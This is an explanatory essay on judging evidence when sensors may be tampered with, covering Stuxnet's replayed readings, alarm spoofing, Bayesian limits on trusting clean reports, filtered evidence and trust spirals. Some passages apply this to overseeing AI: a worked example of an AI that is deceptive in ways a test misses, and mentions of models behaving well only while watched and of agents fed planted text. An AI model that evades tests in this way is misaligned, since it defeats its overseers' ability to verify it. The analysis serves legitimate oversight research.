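# Reasoning and deciding when the evidence may have been planted: overseers, compromised sensors and epistemic spirals

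## The problem of a sensor that an adversary may control

Reasoning under possible sensor tampering is the problem of deciding what to believe and do when an opponent may control the instruments that supply the evidence. It arises whenever someone monitors from a distance, as when a bank relies on a burglar alarm, an intelligence service relies on informants, an engineer relies on gauges, or a company checks the work of an AI system. It differs from ordinary uncertainty because the observation that would show whether the sensor has been tampered with usually comes through that same sensor.

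Suppose a guard has to protect a diamond in a locked vault and can see inside only through one camera. The screen shows the diamond, but a thief may already have altered the camera to show a diamond whether or not one is there. If the guard looks again, the screen will show the diamond again, and it is hard to say what the second look adds. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses a similar vault to pose a problem in AI research, though the guard's difficulty can arise without AI.

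The guard is an overseer, meaning a person, institution or machine that must judge a situation from reports it cannot fully verify. The camera is a sensor, a term that here also covers informants, test results and monitoring programs. Tampering is deliberate interference that makes a sensor report something other than what it would have reported if left alone.

Attackers have falsified the readings of real instruments. The malicious program Stuxnet targeted the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, and Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, worked out from its code what it was meant to do. One of its two attack routines was designed to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. It recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings, then closed valves while playing the recording back in a loop. The loop fed the control room screens and any software alarms. The plant's own control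 program also kept running on the false readings, but its commands no longer had any effect. This design is certain, but the damage Stuxnet did is not known for sure because the number of controllers it infected is unknown.

Langner points out that only Stuxnet's earlier routine used the looped recording, which popular accounts often attribute to the whole of Stuxnet. The later routine, which changed the speed of the centrifuge rotors, was cruder. It suspended the legitimate control code, so the controller's memory stopped updating. Any display that drew on that memory would have kept showing the last normal speed, which shows that a sensor reading can mislead just by being out of date.

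A burglar can defeat an alarm by faking the signal that all is well. *Locks and Alarms*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes a thief who phones an art gallery, pretends to be from its alarm company and asks for the serial number of the alarm controller. On a badly designed system, that number is also the secret key that protects the alarm's messages. The thief buys an identical controller for $200 and splices it into the gallery's phone line, where it keeps reporting that all is well. The chapter also describes a real burglary in 1981, in which burglars cut off the alarm at a warehouse in Hackensack, New Jersey, attached a homemade device to an outside cable to keep the line's voltage from dropping, and stole $1.5 million in jade and gold.

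### Error and tampering

A camera can also produce a false frame without any tampering, as when a cable picks up interference or the light changes. JCGM, the international committee behind the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the component of error that varies unpredictably when a measurement is repeated. Its average over infinitely many repetitions is generally taken to be zero. Averaging repeated readings therefore reduces random error. If the errors are independent, the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings, so the average of a hundred readings is ten times as precise as a single reading.

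Averaging doesn't remove every error. If a scale always reads two grams heavy, the average of its readings will be two grams heavy too. But the offset doesn't change while someone measures it with a reference weight, so they can subtract it from later readings.

Tampering defeats the first of these remedies, taking more readings, and can defeat the second, calibration. The tamperer chose the false reading for its effect on whoever is watching, so further readings will repeat it. Stuxnet's loop would show an operator the same 21 seconds of readings about 170 times in an hour, and the repeats would add no information. A tamperer who learns that a calibration test is coming can let the sensor work normally until the test ends.

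In *Progress and Entropy*, a chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener distinguished two kinds of opponent, which he called devils. The scientist's opponent is disorder, which Wiener called an Augustinian devil. It may take all our resources to uncover, but it does not then change its ways to confuse us further. A Manichaean devil bluffs, keeps his policy secret, and changes it if he sees that we have begun to work it out. Wiener thought the two call for different temperaments. A physicist is judged by his best days and can recover from bad ones, because nature will not exploit them, whereas a chess player can lose to an alert opponent through one mistake. He added that good science requires treating the opponent as honourable, but that this habit tends to make scientists the dupes of unprincipled people in war and politics.

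Computer security has a version of this problem. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasts programming "Murphy's computer", where things fail at random, with programming "Satan's computer", a phrase coined by Anderson and his colleague Roger Needham. On Satan's computer, an intelligent adversary repeatedly makes things fail in the worst way at the worst time. Reliability under random faults is therefore poor evidence of safety against an adversary. For example, ten years of operation without a fault show that a camera's cables are sound, but very little about what would happen if a thief tampered with it.

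Tampering can be hard to tell from ordinary failure, and a skilled adversary will make sure that it is. The centrifuges at Natanz were already unreliable, and the operators were used to seeing a few out of action on their screens. Langner argues that whoever designed the pressure attack avoided wrecking hundreds of machines at once because engineers would have found the cause fairly easily. The attackers more likely wanted to strain the rotors so that they broke early, at some later time, as if they had simply worn out. An overseer who has come to accept a certain rate of error gives an adversary room to tamper unnoticed within that rate.

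### What one clean frame is worth

Before considering what a thief does to the evidence, we need to know how strong it is when no thief is near the camera. Probability theory gives an exact answer. The prior is the probability that the guard gives to a theft before looking at the screen, and the posterior is the probability after looking. The guard gets from the prior to the posterior using the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence by how many times more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under another. If the ratio is 1, both hypotheses predict the observation equally well, so it should not change anyone's mind.

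Bayes' theorem, which bears the name of the British cleric Thomas Bayes, connects them. It is easiest to use in odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a 5% chance of theft is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. In the odds form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets out, the theorem is a single multiplication:

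posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this vault example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy to follow. Before looking, the guard puts the chance of theft at 5%. The camera is right 99% of the time, whether the diamond is there or gone. A single frame shows the diamond in place.

- If the diamond is safe, the chance of such a frame is 0.99.
- If a thief has taken it, the camera shows a diamond only by mistake, and the chance is 0.01.
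- The likelihood ratio in favour of "safe" is 0.99 / 0.01 = 99.
- The prior odds of "safe" are 19 to 1, so the posterior odds are 19 × 99 = 1,881 to 1.

A single frame from an honest camera has cut the chance of theft from 5% to 1 in 1,882, or about 0.05%. If the frame had shown an empty pedestal, the ratio of 99 would have favoured theft, and the guard's estimate would have risen from 5% to about 84%. That is far short of certainty, because thefts were rare to start with and some empty frames are the camera's mistakes.

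A second clean frame multiplies the odds by 99 again, to about 186,000 to 1, if the camera's errors on the two frames are independent. If one bad cable would spoil both frames, the second largely repeats the first and should multiply the odds by much less than 99.

The ratio of 0.99 to 0.01 is large mainly because the denominator is small. Raising the numerator to 1 would only increase the ratio from 99 to 100. A clean frame is good evidence because it would be rare if the diamond were gone, and an adversary alters the camera to make clean frames common in that case.

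Possible tampering can also make it harder for people with different starting opinions to argue productively. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who disagree about a hypothesis can often still agree on how well it predicts the data, for instance because they know how frequently such data turn up when it is true. They then differ only in their priors. If two guards both accept the manufacturer's 99%, enough frames will bring their opinions together. But the manufacturer presumably tested a camera that no one had tampered with. If one guard thinks a thief has got to the camera and the other does not, they disagree about what a clean frame would mean, and seeing the same frames may not bring them closer to agreement.

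### Spirals and paralysis

An epistemic spiral is a feedback loop in which a belief about a source changes how someone reads its reports, and that reading strengthens the belief. A spiral can start when an overseer's interpretation of a report depends on whether the overseer trusts its source, and it can increase either trust or distrust.

The spiral towards distrust starts when the guard half suspects the camera. The picture is sharp and steady, but the guard reasons that a competent thief would supply exactly such a picture. The guard therefore grows more suspicious and trusts the next steady picture even less. A flickering picture would also have raised the guard's suspicion, because it would have looked like the work of a clumsy thief.

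The guard can spiral into false confidence by trusting the camera and counting each clean frame as another correct report. After a month the camera has a perfect record by this count, even though nobody has compared any frame with the pedestal. Because of that record, the guard stops asking anyone to open the vault and look.

Either guard may be right, since there may really be a thief and the trusted camera may be sound. The mistake is that each guard's belief grew stronger for reasons unrelated to the state of the vault.

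An adversary can start a spiral on purpose. *Locks and Alarms* observes that a thief can defeat a burglar alarm by persuading the guards that it has become unreliable. The thief waits for a stormy night, sets off the alarm and hides in the bushes. The guards come out, find nothing and go back inside. Half an hour later the thief sets it off again, the guards stay where they are, and he breaks in. The alarm worked correctly both times. The guards took the first ring for a fault, which made the second look like a fault too, and because nobody went to check, the second ring did not restore their trust in the alarm. Many police forces have rules that follow the same pattern. After three to five false alarms a year from one site, they will not send a car until the alarm company or a keyholder has been to look.

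Distrust can also spread until it causes sceptical paralysis, the state of being unable to believe or act because every observation might be false. A guard in this state distrusts the camera, then the colleague who says the camera is fine, then the technician who inspected it, since a thief could have bribed them both. The guard neither raises the alarm nor stands down. This helps a thief nearly as much as fooling the guard would, and it may take less work.

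"Epistemic spiral" is not a settled technical term. Philosophers have written about "epistemic feedback loops", but that phrase can refer to a slightly different case, in which a person's own wish or fear helps produce the evidence that later seems to confirm it. No single field covers the subject, and the relevant literatures overlap less than one would hope. Probability theory covers how to update on a report of doubtful origin, and economics covers informants who have a stake in what the listener concludes. Philosophers have written for centuries about deceptions that no test could reveal. Intelligence analysts have had to deal with planted sources, engineers with attacks on control systems, such as the one at Natanz, and AI researchers with models that may behave well only while someone is watching.

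Together they have to answer three questions for the guard: what to believe, how to check, and what to do meanwhile. The first is about probabilities, and how much a clean frame should still count once a thief may have touched the camera. Checking means finding evidence that the thief has not also tampered with. At Natanz, for example, the rotor attack slowed at least 164 centrifuges from 63,000 revolutions per minute almost to a standstill and then sped them up again. Langner remarks that experienced staff in the hall should have been able to hear this, whatever the displays showed, if they had taken off their ear protection.

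Checking a sensor takes time, which makes it awkward to decide what to do in the meantime. Military doctrine has long valued speed. The American fighter pilot John Boyd described combat as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, in which the faster pilot wins. In *Agentic AI’s OODA Loop Problem*, Schneier and Raghavan (2025) apply the loop to AI agents, programs that act by themselves on what they read, often on the open internet where anyone can plant text. They argue that a fast loop is no advantage when the adversary supplies the observations, and that it can do harm because it leaves less time to verify them. But responding slowly can also do harm. In one of the art thefts in *Locks and Alarms*, the thief is on his motorbike within a minute of the alarm, and the police take twelve minutes to arrive.

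## Updating beliefs when the evidence may have been planted

One clean frame cut the guard's estimate of the chance of theft from 5% to about 0.05%, but that calculation assumed nobody had tampered with the camera. If a thief may have done so, Bayes' theorem still applies and the prior is still 5%, but the likelihood ratio of 99 is too high.

### One clean frame from a doubtful camera

The guard needs one more number, the tampering probability t. This is the chance that a thief who has taken the diamond has also made the camera show it in place. Set t at 5%, and suppose that nobody touches the camera except to cover up a theft. If the diamond is safe, a clean frame still has probability 0.99. If it is gone, a clean frame can come from a rigged camera, which always shows a diamond, or from an honest camera making one of its rare mistakes:

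P(clean frame, if stolen) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595

likelihood ratio = 0.99 / 0.0595 ≈ 16.6

The odds of "safe" rise from 19 to 1 to about 316 to 1, which leaves a 0.32% chance of theft. That is six times the chance with the honest camera but still far below the original 5%, so a guard who ignored the frame would also be making a mistake.

| Tampering probability t | Likelihood ratio of one clean frame | Chance of theft afterwards |
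|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 0.05% |
| 1% | 49.7 | 0.11% |
| 5% | 16.6 | 0.32% |
| 20% | 4.8 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.6% |
| 100% | 0.99 | 5.05% |

A 1% chance of tampering halves a clean frame's value as evidence, because it matches the camera's error rate. In the last row, a clean frame is very slightly bad news, because an untampered camera sometimes glitches and a rigged one never does.

Possible tampering barely weakens a frame showing an empty pedestal as evidence of theft. With t at 5%, the frame's ratio in favour of theft falls from 99 to 94, and the guard would put the chance of theft at 83% instead of 84%. Possible tampering mainly weakens the reports that the tamperer would want to fake, which here are the reassuring ones. The burglar who wears guards down with false alarms makes the alarms weaker evidence instead.

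Before the guard looked, the chance that the camera was rigged was 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. A clean frame raises it only to 0.265%, because the guard expected a clean frame anyway. If someone then opens the vault and finds the diamond gone, the probability that the camera was rigged rises to 84%, because tampering accounts for 0.05 of the 0.0595 chance of a clean frame when the diamond is missing.

The 5%, the 0.265% and the 84% are easy to confuse, and people make a similar mistake with DNA evidence. They treat a laboratory's false positive rate as the chance that a particular reported match is wrong, which Thompson, Taroni and Aitken (2003), in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*, call the false positive fallacy. Suppose a laboratory wrongly reports a match for one in a thousand pairs of samples that don't match. If the police found the suspect by searching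 a database, the odds against that person being the source might have been 1,000 to 1 beforehand. The reported match would only make the odds about even, so it would have about a one in two chance of being wrong.

### Why more frames stop helping

If the thief's tampering worked on each frame separately, with a fresh 5% chance every time, two clean frames would multiply the odds by 16.6 twice. A rigged camera usually stays rigged, though. For n clean frames in a row, with independent errors when the camera is honest, the total likelihood ratio is

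0.99ⁿ / (t + (1 − t) × 0.01ⁿ)

The top of this fraction is never more than 1 and the bottom is always more than t, so the ratio stays below 1/t, which is 20 when t is 5%. The guard's odds can't pass 19 × 20 = 380 to 1, and the chance of theft can't fall below about 0.26%, however long the guard watches. Two frames bring the ratio to 19.6. Three frames from a camera known not to be compromised would have made the odds about 18 million to 1.

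The limit also holds against a cleverer thief, whose rig copies an honest camera exactly, glitches included. Whatever sequence of frames appears, its probability after a theft is then at least t times its probability if the diamond is safe. No sequence can favour "safe" by more than 1/t. To get past the limit, the guard needs a reason to lower t or some evidence that the rig doesn't control. (Whether 380 to 1 is good enough to act on depends on the stakes.)

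With the cruder rig, which only ever shows a diamond, a long enough run of clean frames becomes evidence of theft. An untampered camera glitches occasionally, so 0.99ⁿ shrinks as n grows. The ratio peaks at two frames and then declines, and at 299 frames it drops below 1, where an unbroken run starts to favor theft. A thief who knew this would add an occasional glitch to avoid suspicion.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same effect in police line-ups. They used error rates from staged-crime experiments, in which a witness identified a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They then supposed that a small share of line-ups are biased, so that each witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, whether or not the suspect is guilty. If the odds of guilt start even and 1% of line-ups are biased, no number of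 unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. If only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, the probability of guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and is lower with ten than with three.

The paper connects this to an old rule of Jewish law that a defendant went free if every judge of the Sanhedrin found him guilty. The arithmetic fits the rule, but the Talmud passage it quotes gives a different reason, which is that the court had to put off sentencing until the next day in the hope of finding something in the defendant's favour.

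DNA evidence meets a similar limit. Thompson and colleagues give the likelihood ratio of a reported match as

1 / (RMP + FPP × (1 − RMP))

where RMP is the probability that a random person has the same profile and FPP is the probability that the laboratory reports a match that isn't there. FPP plays the part of t. A jury may hear that the profile occurs in one person in a billion. If the laboratory makes one false match in a thousand, though, the evidence is worth a factor of about a thousand. When they wrote, experts put laboratory error somewhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and juries rarely heard a figure for it.

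A second test helps only if it wouldn't repeat the first one's mistake. In 1993 a jury in Tulsa, Oklahoma convicted Timothy Durham of rape, although eleven witnesses placed him in another state. A DNA test had matched him because the laboratory hadn't fully separated the victim's DNA from the attacker's, and the mixture happened to look like Durham's profile. Rereading that result in the same way would have repeated the error. Durham left prison in 1997, after other DNA tests excluded him.

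The limit makes several modest pieces of evidence safer than one overwhelming piece, provided that no single fault or thief could compromise them all. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), on probability in forensics, compares one item that multiplies the odds by ten billion with ten independent items that multiply them by ten each. The two are equally strong if every item is genuine. But if each item has a one in a thousand chance of being fake, the single strong item is worth only a factor of about 1,000, while the ten weak ones are worth about 9.9 each, or nine billion together. If one forger could have faked all ten at once, they too would be worth no more than a factor of 1,000.

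### Why a marvellous report raises belief in trickery

The same limit explains why a spectacular result can fail to convince anyone. The physicist E. T. Jaynes worked through an example in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook *Probability Theory*. In a card-guessing experiment that Soal and Bateman described in 1954, chance alone would give one right answer in five, or about 7,420 in 37,100 trials, with a standard deviation of about 77. Gloria Stewart reportedly got 9,410. The hypothesis that she could really guess at that rate fits the data better than pure chance does by a factor of about 10¹³⁶. If telepathy and chance were the only possibilities, no reasonable prior against telepathy could outweigh that factor.

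Jaynes points out that readers of the report have more explanations to consider than chance and telepathy. Someone may have kept careless records or left out Stewart's bad days. Stewart may have used a small mirror, or the experimenters may have invented the results. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", even the innocent ones. Each could produce the reported score about as easily as telepathy could. The data rule out chance but leave the relative probabilities of the other hypotheses unchanged.

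Jaynes put his prior for telepathy at one in ten billion. If a reader gives deception a prior of, say, one in a thousand, then once chance is ruled out, deception is ten million times as probable as telepathy, and the reader is almost certain that deception occurred. More trials would not change this, because a trick that works for 37,100 cards will work for more.

On Jaynes's own model, the evidence in this example raises the probability of telepathy from one in ten billion to one in ten million, so his claim that such evidence has the opposite of its intended effect is a little too strong. The thousandfold increase is the 1/t limit again, with the prior probability of deception in place of t. For the probability of telepathy to fall, the reported score would have to be more than a thousand times as probable under deception as under telepathy.

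This way of reasoning will sometimes reject the truth. Educated people in eighteenth-century France, including the young Laplace, dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky until meteorites fell at Laigle in 1803 and left fragments that scientists could study. Jaynes met similar disbelief when he and a colleague, G. L. Bretthorst, found a way of analysing signals that improved resolution by orders of magnitude. He thought people would have believed a 50% improvement at once, but the real figure made them look like charlatans. They won over the doubters by giving away their programs, so that anyone could try the method on data they chose themselves. This made deception less likely, which a longer list of successes would not have done.

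### Evidence has to be able to point both ways

Since a clean frame can be a thief's work, it is tempting to treat it as a sign of theft. Probability theory puts a strict condition on this. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, gives the condition its name. Before looking at the evidence, the average of the beliefs someone might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must equal the belief they hold now:

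P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

The vault example follows this rule. When t is 5%, the guard has a 94.3% chance of seeing a clean frame, which lowers the probability of theft to 0.32%. The guard has a 5.7% chance of seeing an empty pedestal, which raises it to 83%. Weighted by their chances, these two probabilities average to 5%, the guard's initial estimate. Someone who thinks a clean frame would raise the probability of theft therefore has to accept that an empty pedestal would lower it.

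Yudkowsky takes an example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. A bad life counted as proof of guilt, and so did a good one, because witches were thought to take care to appear virtuous. Each trial showed only one half of this argument, so the trick was hard to see. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* also describes a modern case, in which Earl Warren, then attorney general of California, told a congressional hearing in February 1942 that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was the most ominous sign of all.

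An example about AI from an online discussion shows how Warren's idea differs from a similar one that is sound. Suppose an AI system is equally likely to be honest, deceptive in a way that a test will detect, or deceptive in a way that the test will miss, and the test finds nothing.

| | Before the test | After it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Detectably deceptive | 1/3 | 0 |
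| Undetectably deceptive | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Deceptive in either way | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The clean result lowers the probability of deception from 2/3 to 1/2, as one would expect, but raises the probability of undetectable deception from 1/3 to 1/2. Both changes are consistent with the conservation rule, because the test also had a one in three chance of exposing the system, which would have raised the first probability to 1 and lowered the second to 0.

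So someone who says "this makes me more worried about a really good deceiver" may be right. But the clean result raised the probability that the system is honest by the same factor of one and a half, so it gives no reason to favour the skilled deceiver over the honest system. Any such reason has to come from other evidence, such as signs of deception in similar but weaker systems. Warren's argument has the same flaw. If saboteurs might have been waiting for an invasion, the quiet months made that more probable, but they raised the probability that there were no saboteurs by the same factor. They also made sabotage of any kind less probable overall.

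### True reports that someone has selected

A source can mislead by choosing which true observations to report. Observations selected this way are called filtered evidence. Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) describes a clever arguer whose job is to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer may state only truths, and points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. The stamp is real evidence, but an arguer with enough features to choose from could lead a buyer who updates on each fact in turn to almost any conclusion.

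Yudkowsky's way out is to update on the fact that the speaker said it. Take a coin that is equally likely to favour heads two to one or tails two to one. Someone flips it ten times and says that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The probability that the coin favours heads depends on how the speaker chose those flips:

- If the speaker picked the three flips before seeing any results, the heads count in full. Each doubles the odds, and the answer is 8/9, or 89%.
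- If the speaker looked for three heads to report, picked them at random from those available, and would have kept quiet with fewer, the answer is about 59%. A coin that favours tails will still give at least three heads in ten flips about 70% of the time.
- If the speaker lists every head, the other seven flips were tails and the answer is about 6%.

The words are the same and true in all three cases, so the listener needs a model of the speaker's selection rule, just as the guard needs a value for t.

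Throwing out all selected evidence would be a mistake. Yudkowsky warns that people can use "that argument was filtered" as an excuse to ignore anything unwelcome. Someone who already knows a subject well has probably heard the best points on both sides and can judge a partisan's facts as they stand. Selected evidence is most dangerous for someone new to the subject who hears only one side.

The Monty Hall puzzle is the most famous case of a selection rule that people overlook. A car is behind one of three doors, and a contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 and shows a goat. Suppose he always opens another door with a goat. If the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he opens door 3 with probability q. The probability that the car is behind door 1 is then q / (1 + q). If he chooses at random, q is 1/2 and the answer is 1/3,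 so switching wins two times in three. Many people instead think doors 1 and 2 are equally likely. Other rules can change the advice. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the car, as in one of Yudkowsky's variations, switching always loses.

Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, explain when an agent can safely ignore the selection rule. They distinguish a naive space, which lists only the possible states of the world (where the car is), from a sophisticated space, which also lists what the agent might have observed in each state. Updating in the sophisticated space is always correct. Updating in the naive space gives the same answer only if the agent is equally likely to receive a given report in every state that the report leaves open, a condition statisticians call "coarsening at random".

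The Monty Hall problem fails this condition. When the host opens door 3, naive updating is right only if q is 1. But then he opens door 2 only when the car is behind door 3, which makes naive updating wrong whenever he opens door 2, so no host can make it right for both doors. Grünwald and Halpern prove that the condition is certain to hold only if the possible reports never overlap, as when a form asks for a decade of birth.

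They also describe a process that always satisfies the condition and fits honest sensors well. Something picks a sensor without regard to the state of the world, and the sensor and the world then determine what the agent sees. The thief's tampering doesn't fit this process, because he rigs the camera when he takes the diamond. But the reports alone may not reveal the tampering. An earlier theorem by Gill, van der Laan and Robins shows that for any pattern of reports, some innocent process could have produced it. Grünwald and Halpern add that this process may be absurd. In Monty Hall, for example, the car would have to be always or never behind the contestant's door. An overseer who knows something about the world from another source can therefore sometimes rule out the innocent explanation.

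### When nobody knows the selection rule

Often the listener doesn't know how the speaker chose what to reveal. One response is to allow for every rule the speaker might have followed. In Monty Hall, if q could be anything from 0 to 1, the probability that the car is behind door 1 could be anything from 0 to 1/2. It was exactly 1/3 before the host opened a door, so his action has made the contestant's opinion vaguer, and it would have done so whichever door he opened.

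Van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Probability Updating*, look for a single answer that does well in the worst case. They treat the problem as a game in which a quizmaster picks true messages to make prediction as hard as possible. For example, someone throws a fair die and says either that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}. On hearing the first message, most people would give each number a probability of 1/4. Their answer is instead 1/3 each for 1 and 2, and 1/6 each for 3 and 4, because a throw of 3 or 4 could have led to either message and its probability is split between them.

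With this answer, a 3 gets probability 1/6 whichever message the quizmaster gives, and the quizmaster gains nothing by favouring one of them. Under a logarithmic score, which penalises forecasters more the less probability they gave to what happened, the worst-case answer has an average penalty of about 1.92 bits a throw, compared with 2 for the naive answer. The gap is the same for every selection rule, so the worst-case answer does better on average however the quizmaster chooses between messages. In Monty Hall, the method gives the familiar probabilities of 1/3 for staying and 2/3 for switching.

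The worst case also depends on what the opponent knows. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) studies two games in which an agent plays against a bookie who picks the true distribution from a set. The games differ in what the bookie knows when he picks. The guard faces a similar difference between a thief who had to set up the rig in advance and one who can adjust it while the guard watches.

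Another approach does not model the source. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) considers an agent who has no view about how information reaches them and so cannot apply Bayes' theorem. The agent adopts whichever belief fits the information and is closest to the old one, by the agent's own measure of distance. This may describe how people behave, but it looks like a poor defence against an adversary, because it uses the content of a message and ignores why it was sent. Rules of this kind can give strange results even when sources are honest. Grünwald and Halpern discuss Judy Benjamin, a soldier lost in a region that is half Red and half Blue territory. Headquarters radios that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in one particular part of it. Under the best-known closest-belief rule, she then concludes that she is probably in Blue territory, though the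 message gave her no apparent reason to think so.

A gap in worst-case updating that matters more for the guard is that it assumes a quizmaster who never lies, while a rigged camera can show false frames. If the guard sets no upper limit on t, the worst case is a rig that makes clean frames as common after a theft as before, so a clean frame is no evidence against a theft. The method therefore needs an upper limit on tampering, and the guard can't get one from the frames.

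A different kind of limit may apply to evidence that is true but cherry-picked. The ordinary strength of evidence can be measured in bits, where one bit doubles the odds. According to one conjecture, posted online without a proof, if you subtract the length of the shortest description of the data and some constant from that strength, whatever is left should count even if an adversary chose the data.

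Suppose the coin from before has been flipped 2,000 times, and an adversary shows 100 of the flips, with 70 heads. Taken at face value, that is 40 bits of evidence in favour of heads. If the adversary picked the flips from all over the sequence, it takes nearly 570 bits to specify which ones they are, so no evidence is left. If they are 100 flips in a row, it takes only 11 bits to specify where the run starts, so about 29 bits are left. The conjecture is plausible because a long run with so many heads is hard to find if the coin favours tails, however hard the adversary searches. But it also seems to need the assumption that the adversary would have shown such a run if the coin did favour heads. That assumption fails in the case of the host who opens a door only when the contestant has picked the car.

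### Can any reasoner do this in full?

These examples work because each has a short list of ways the speaker might behave. Demski's *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* raises a mathematical difficulty for reasoners trying to handle filtered evidence in general. The difficulty grew out of earlier work on "trolling" mathematicians, in which someone shows a reasoner true theorems in an order chosen to manipulate the reasoner's beliefs.

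In outline, four modest demands on a listener can't all be met together: a computer should be able to work out the listener's beliefs, those beliefs should respect logic, the listener should think the speaker honest, and the listener should keep an open mind about what the speaker might say, including statements of mathematics. Such a listener has to give zero probability to hearing anything that logic refutes, because they trust the speaker, and at least a little probability to hearing anything else, because they have an open mind. A program that computed these probabilities could therefore tell which mathematical statements logic refutes. Logicians proved in the 1930s that no program can do this, even for ordinary arithmetic.

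One reader suggested that the real problem is that nobody can have a perfect model of the speaker. Demski disagreed, because each of the assumptions is compatible with having a perfect model of the speaker among one's hypotheses. The reader then argued that a listener can't update perfectly on the fact that a speaker said something, because knowing why the speaker said it could, in the worst case, mean knowing everything the speaker will ever say. This version met with agreement, but also with the objection that the problem is an old one about reasoners with limited computing power and has little to do with honesty or filtering as such. Demski largely conceded the point.

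The objection seems right, and it limits what the argument implies for an overseer. The guard doesn't need to predict every theorem a thief might recite. Using only three hypotheses (safe, stolen, and stolen with a rigged camera) makes the calculation easy, but it leaves no probability for a trick the guard hasn't thought of, such as a glass copy placed on the pedestal in front of an untampered camera.

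## How suspicion can feed on itself

So far the guard has worked with a fixed probability of tampering. Usually an observer has to estimate how far to trust a source, and may have little to go on except the source's own reports. If a report is hard to believe, the observer trusts the source less and gives its next report less weight.

Growing distrust is reasonable up to a point, as it was with the reports of Gloria Stewart's telepathy. It spirals when the observer treats their own lowered trust as another reason for suspicion, even though no new evidence has arrived.

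### Judging a source by its reports

One way to judge a source is to compare its past reports with what turned out to be true. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) calls this method outcome-based. It works for pregnancy tests, because people eventually find out who was pregnant, but the guard can't use it until someone opens the vault. The alternative is to judge a source by how well its reports fit what the observer already believes. People did something like this in the scenario experiments in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018). An observer who uses this method has two unknowns, the truth of the hypothesis and the reliability of the source, and every report is evidence about both.

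Suppose an observer thinks a hypothesis H has a 70% chance of being true and a source has a 50% chance of being reliable. A reliable source is right 90% of the time, and an unreliable one guesses. The source reports that H is false.

| | Before the report | Chance of this report | After the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| H true, source reliable | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| H true, source guessing | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.42 |
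| H false, source reliable | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| H false, source guessing | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.18 |

The last column is the product of the first two numbers in each row, rescaled so that the column adds up to 1. The two rows in which H is true now add up to 0.50, and the two in which the source is reliable add up to about 0.40, so one report has lowered both belief in H and trust in the source.

Doing this in two stages is a tempting mistake that counts the report twice, first as evidence against the source and then, with less weight, as evidence about H. The observer hears the surprising report, lowers trust to 0.40, and only then asks what the report means for H. The report now looks weaker, so belief in H falls only to 0.54. But the table already allowed for the chance that the source was guessing, which is why the report favoured "H is false" by only 7 to 3, instead of the 9 to 1 it would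 have been from a source known to be reliable.

### Several reports from the same source

Even an error of 0.04 can grow. If the source keeps denying H, belief in H, calculated correctly, falls from 0.50 to 0.36 after the second report and 0.26 after the third. Trust in the source recovers over the same reports, from 0.40 to 0.50 and then 0.64, because a source that was only guessing would probably have contradicted itself by now.

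For an observer who starts out 95% sure of H, the method matters much more:

| Reports against H | Joint calculation | Step by step | Trust lowered first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 89% | 89% | 93% |
| 2 | 82% | 85% | 92% |
| 3 | 74% | 83% | 92% |
| 5 | 49% | 82% | 92% |
| 10 | 5% | 81% | 92% |

The last column belongs to the observer who counts each report twice. This observer's trust falls so fast that belief hardly moves after the second report. The "step by step" observer doesn't count anything twice within a single report, but still gets stuck. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) explain why in *Formal models of source reliability*. The truth of H and the reliability of the source are independent at first, but become dependent after one report against H. The source now has only a 17% chance of being reliable if H is true, and a 64% chance if H is false. An observer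 who carries forward only one number for belief and one for trust loses this connection.

The step-by-step method can also err in the other direction. Starting from 0.7, it lowers belief to 0.21 after three denials, which is too low. Its result also depends on the order of the reports. Two opposing reports should leave belief at 0.70, but the step-by-step observer ends at 0.66 if the denial comes first and 0.67 if it comes second. Merdes and colleagues doubt that real people can avoid these errors, since they would have to remember every past report and redo the calculation each time. In a case this small, though, they would only need to remember the four numbers in the first table.

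The joint calculation also goes wrong if it leaves out a possibility. Ten denials were persuasive because the observer had allowed only for reliable sources and guessers, but a planted source would also deny H ten times, whether or not H is true. If the observer gives a planted source a 5% chance and lowers the chance of a guesser to 45%, belief in H falls to 77% after six denials but is back up to 81% after ten, because so many identical reports make a planted source more likely.

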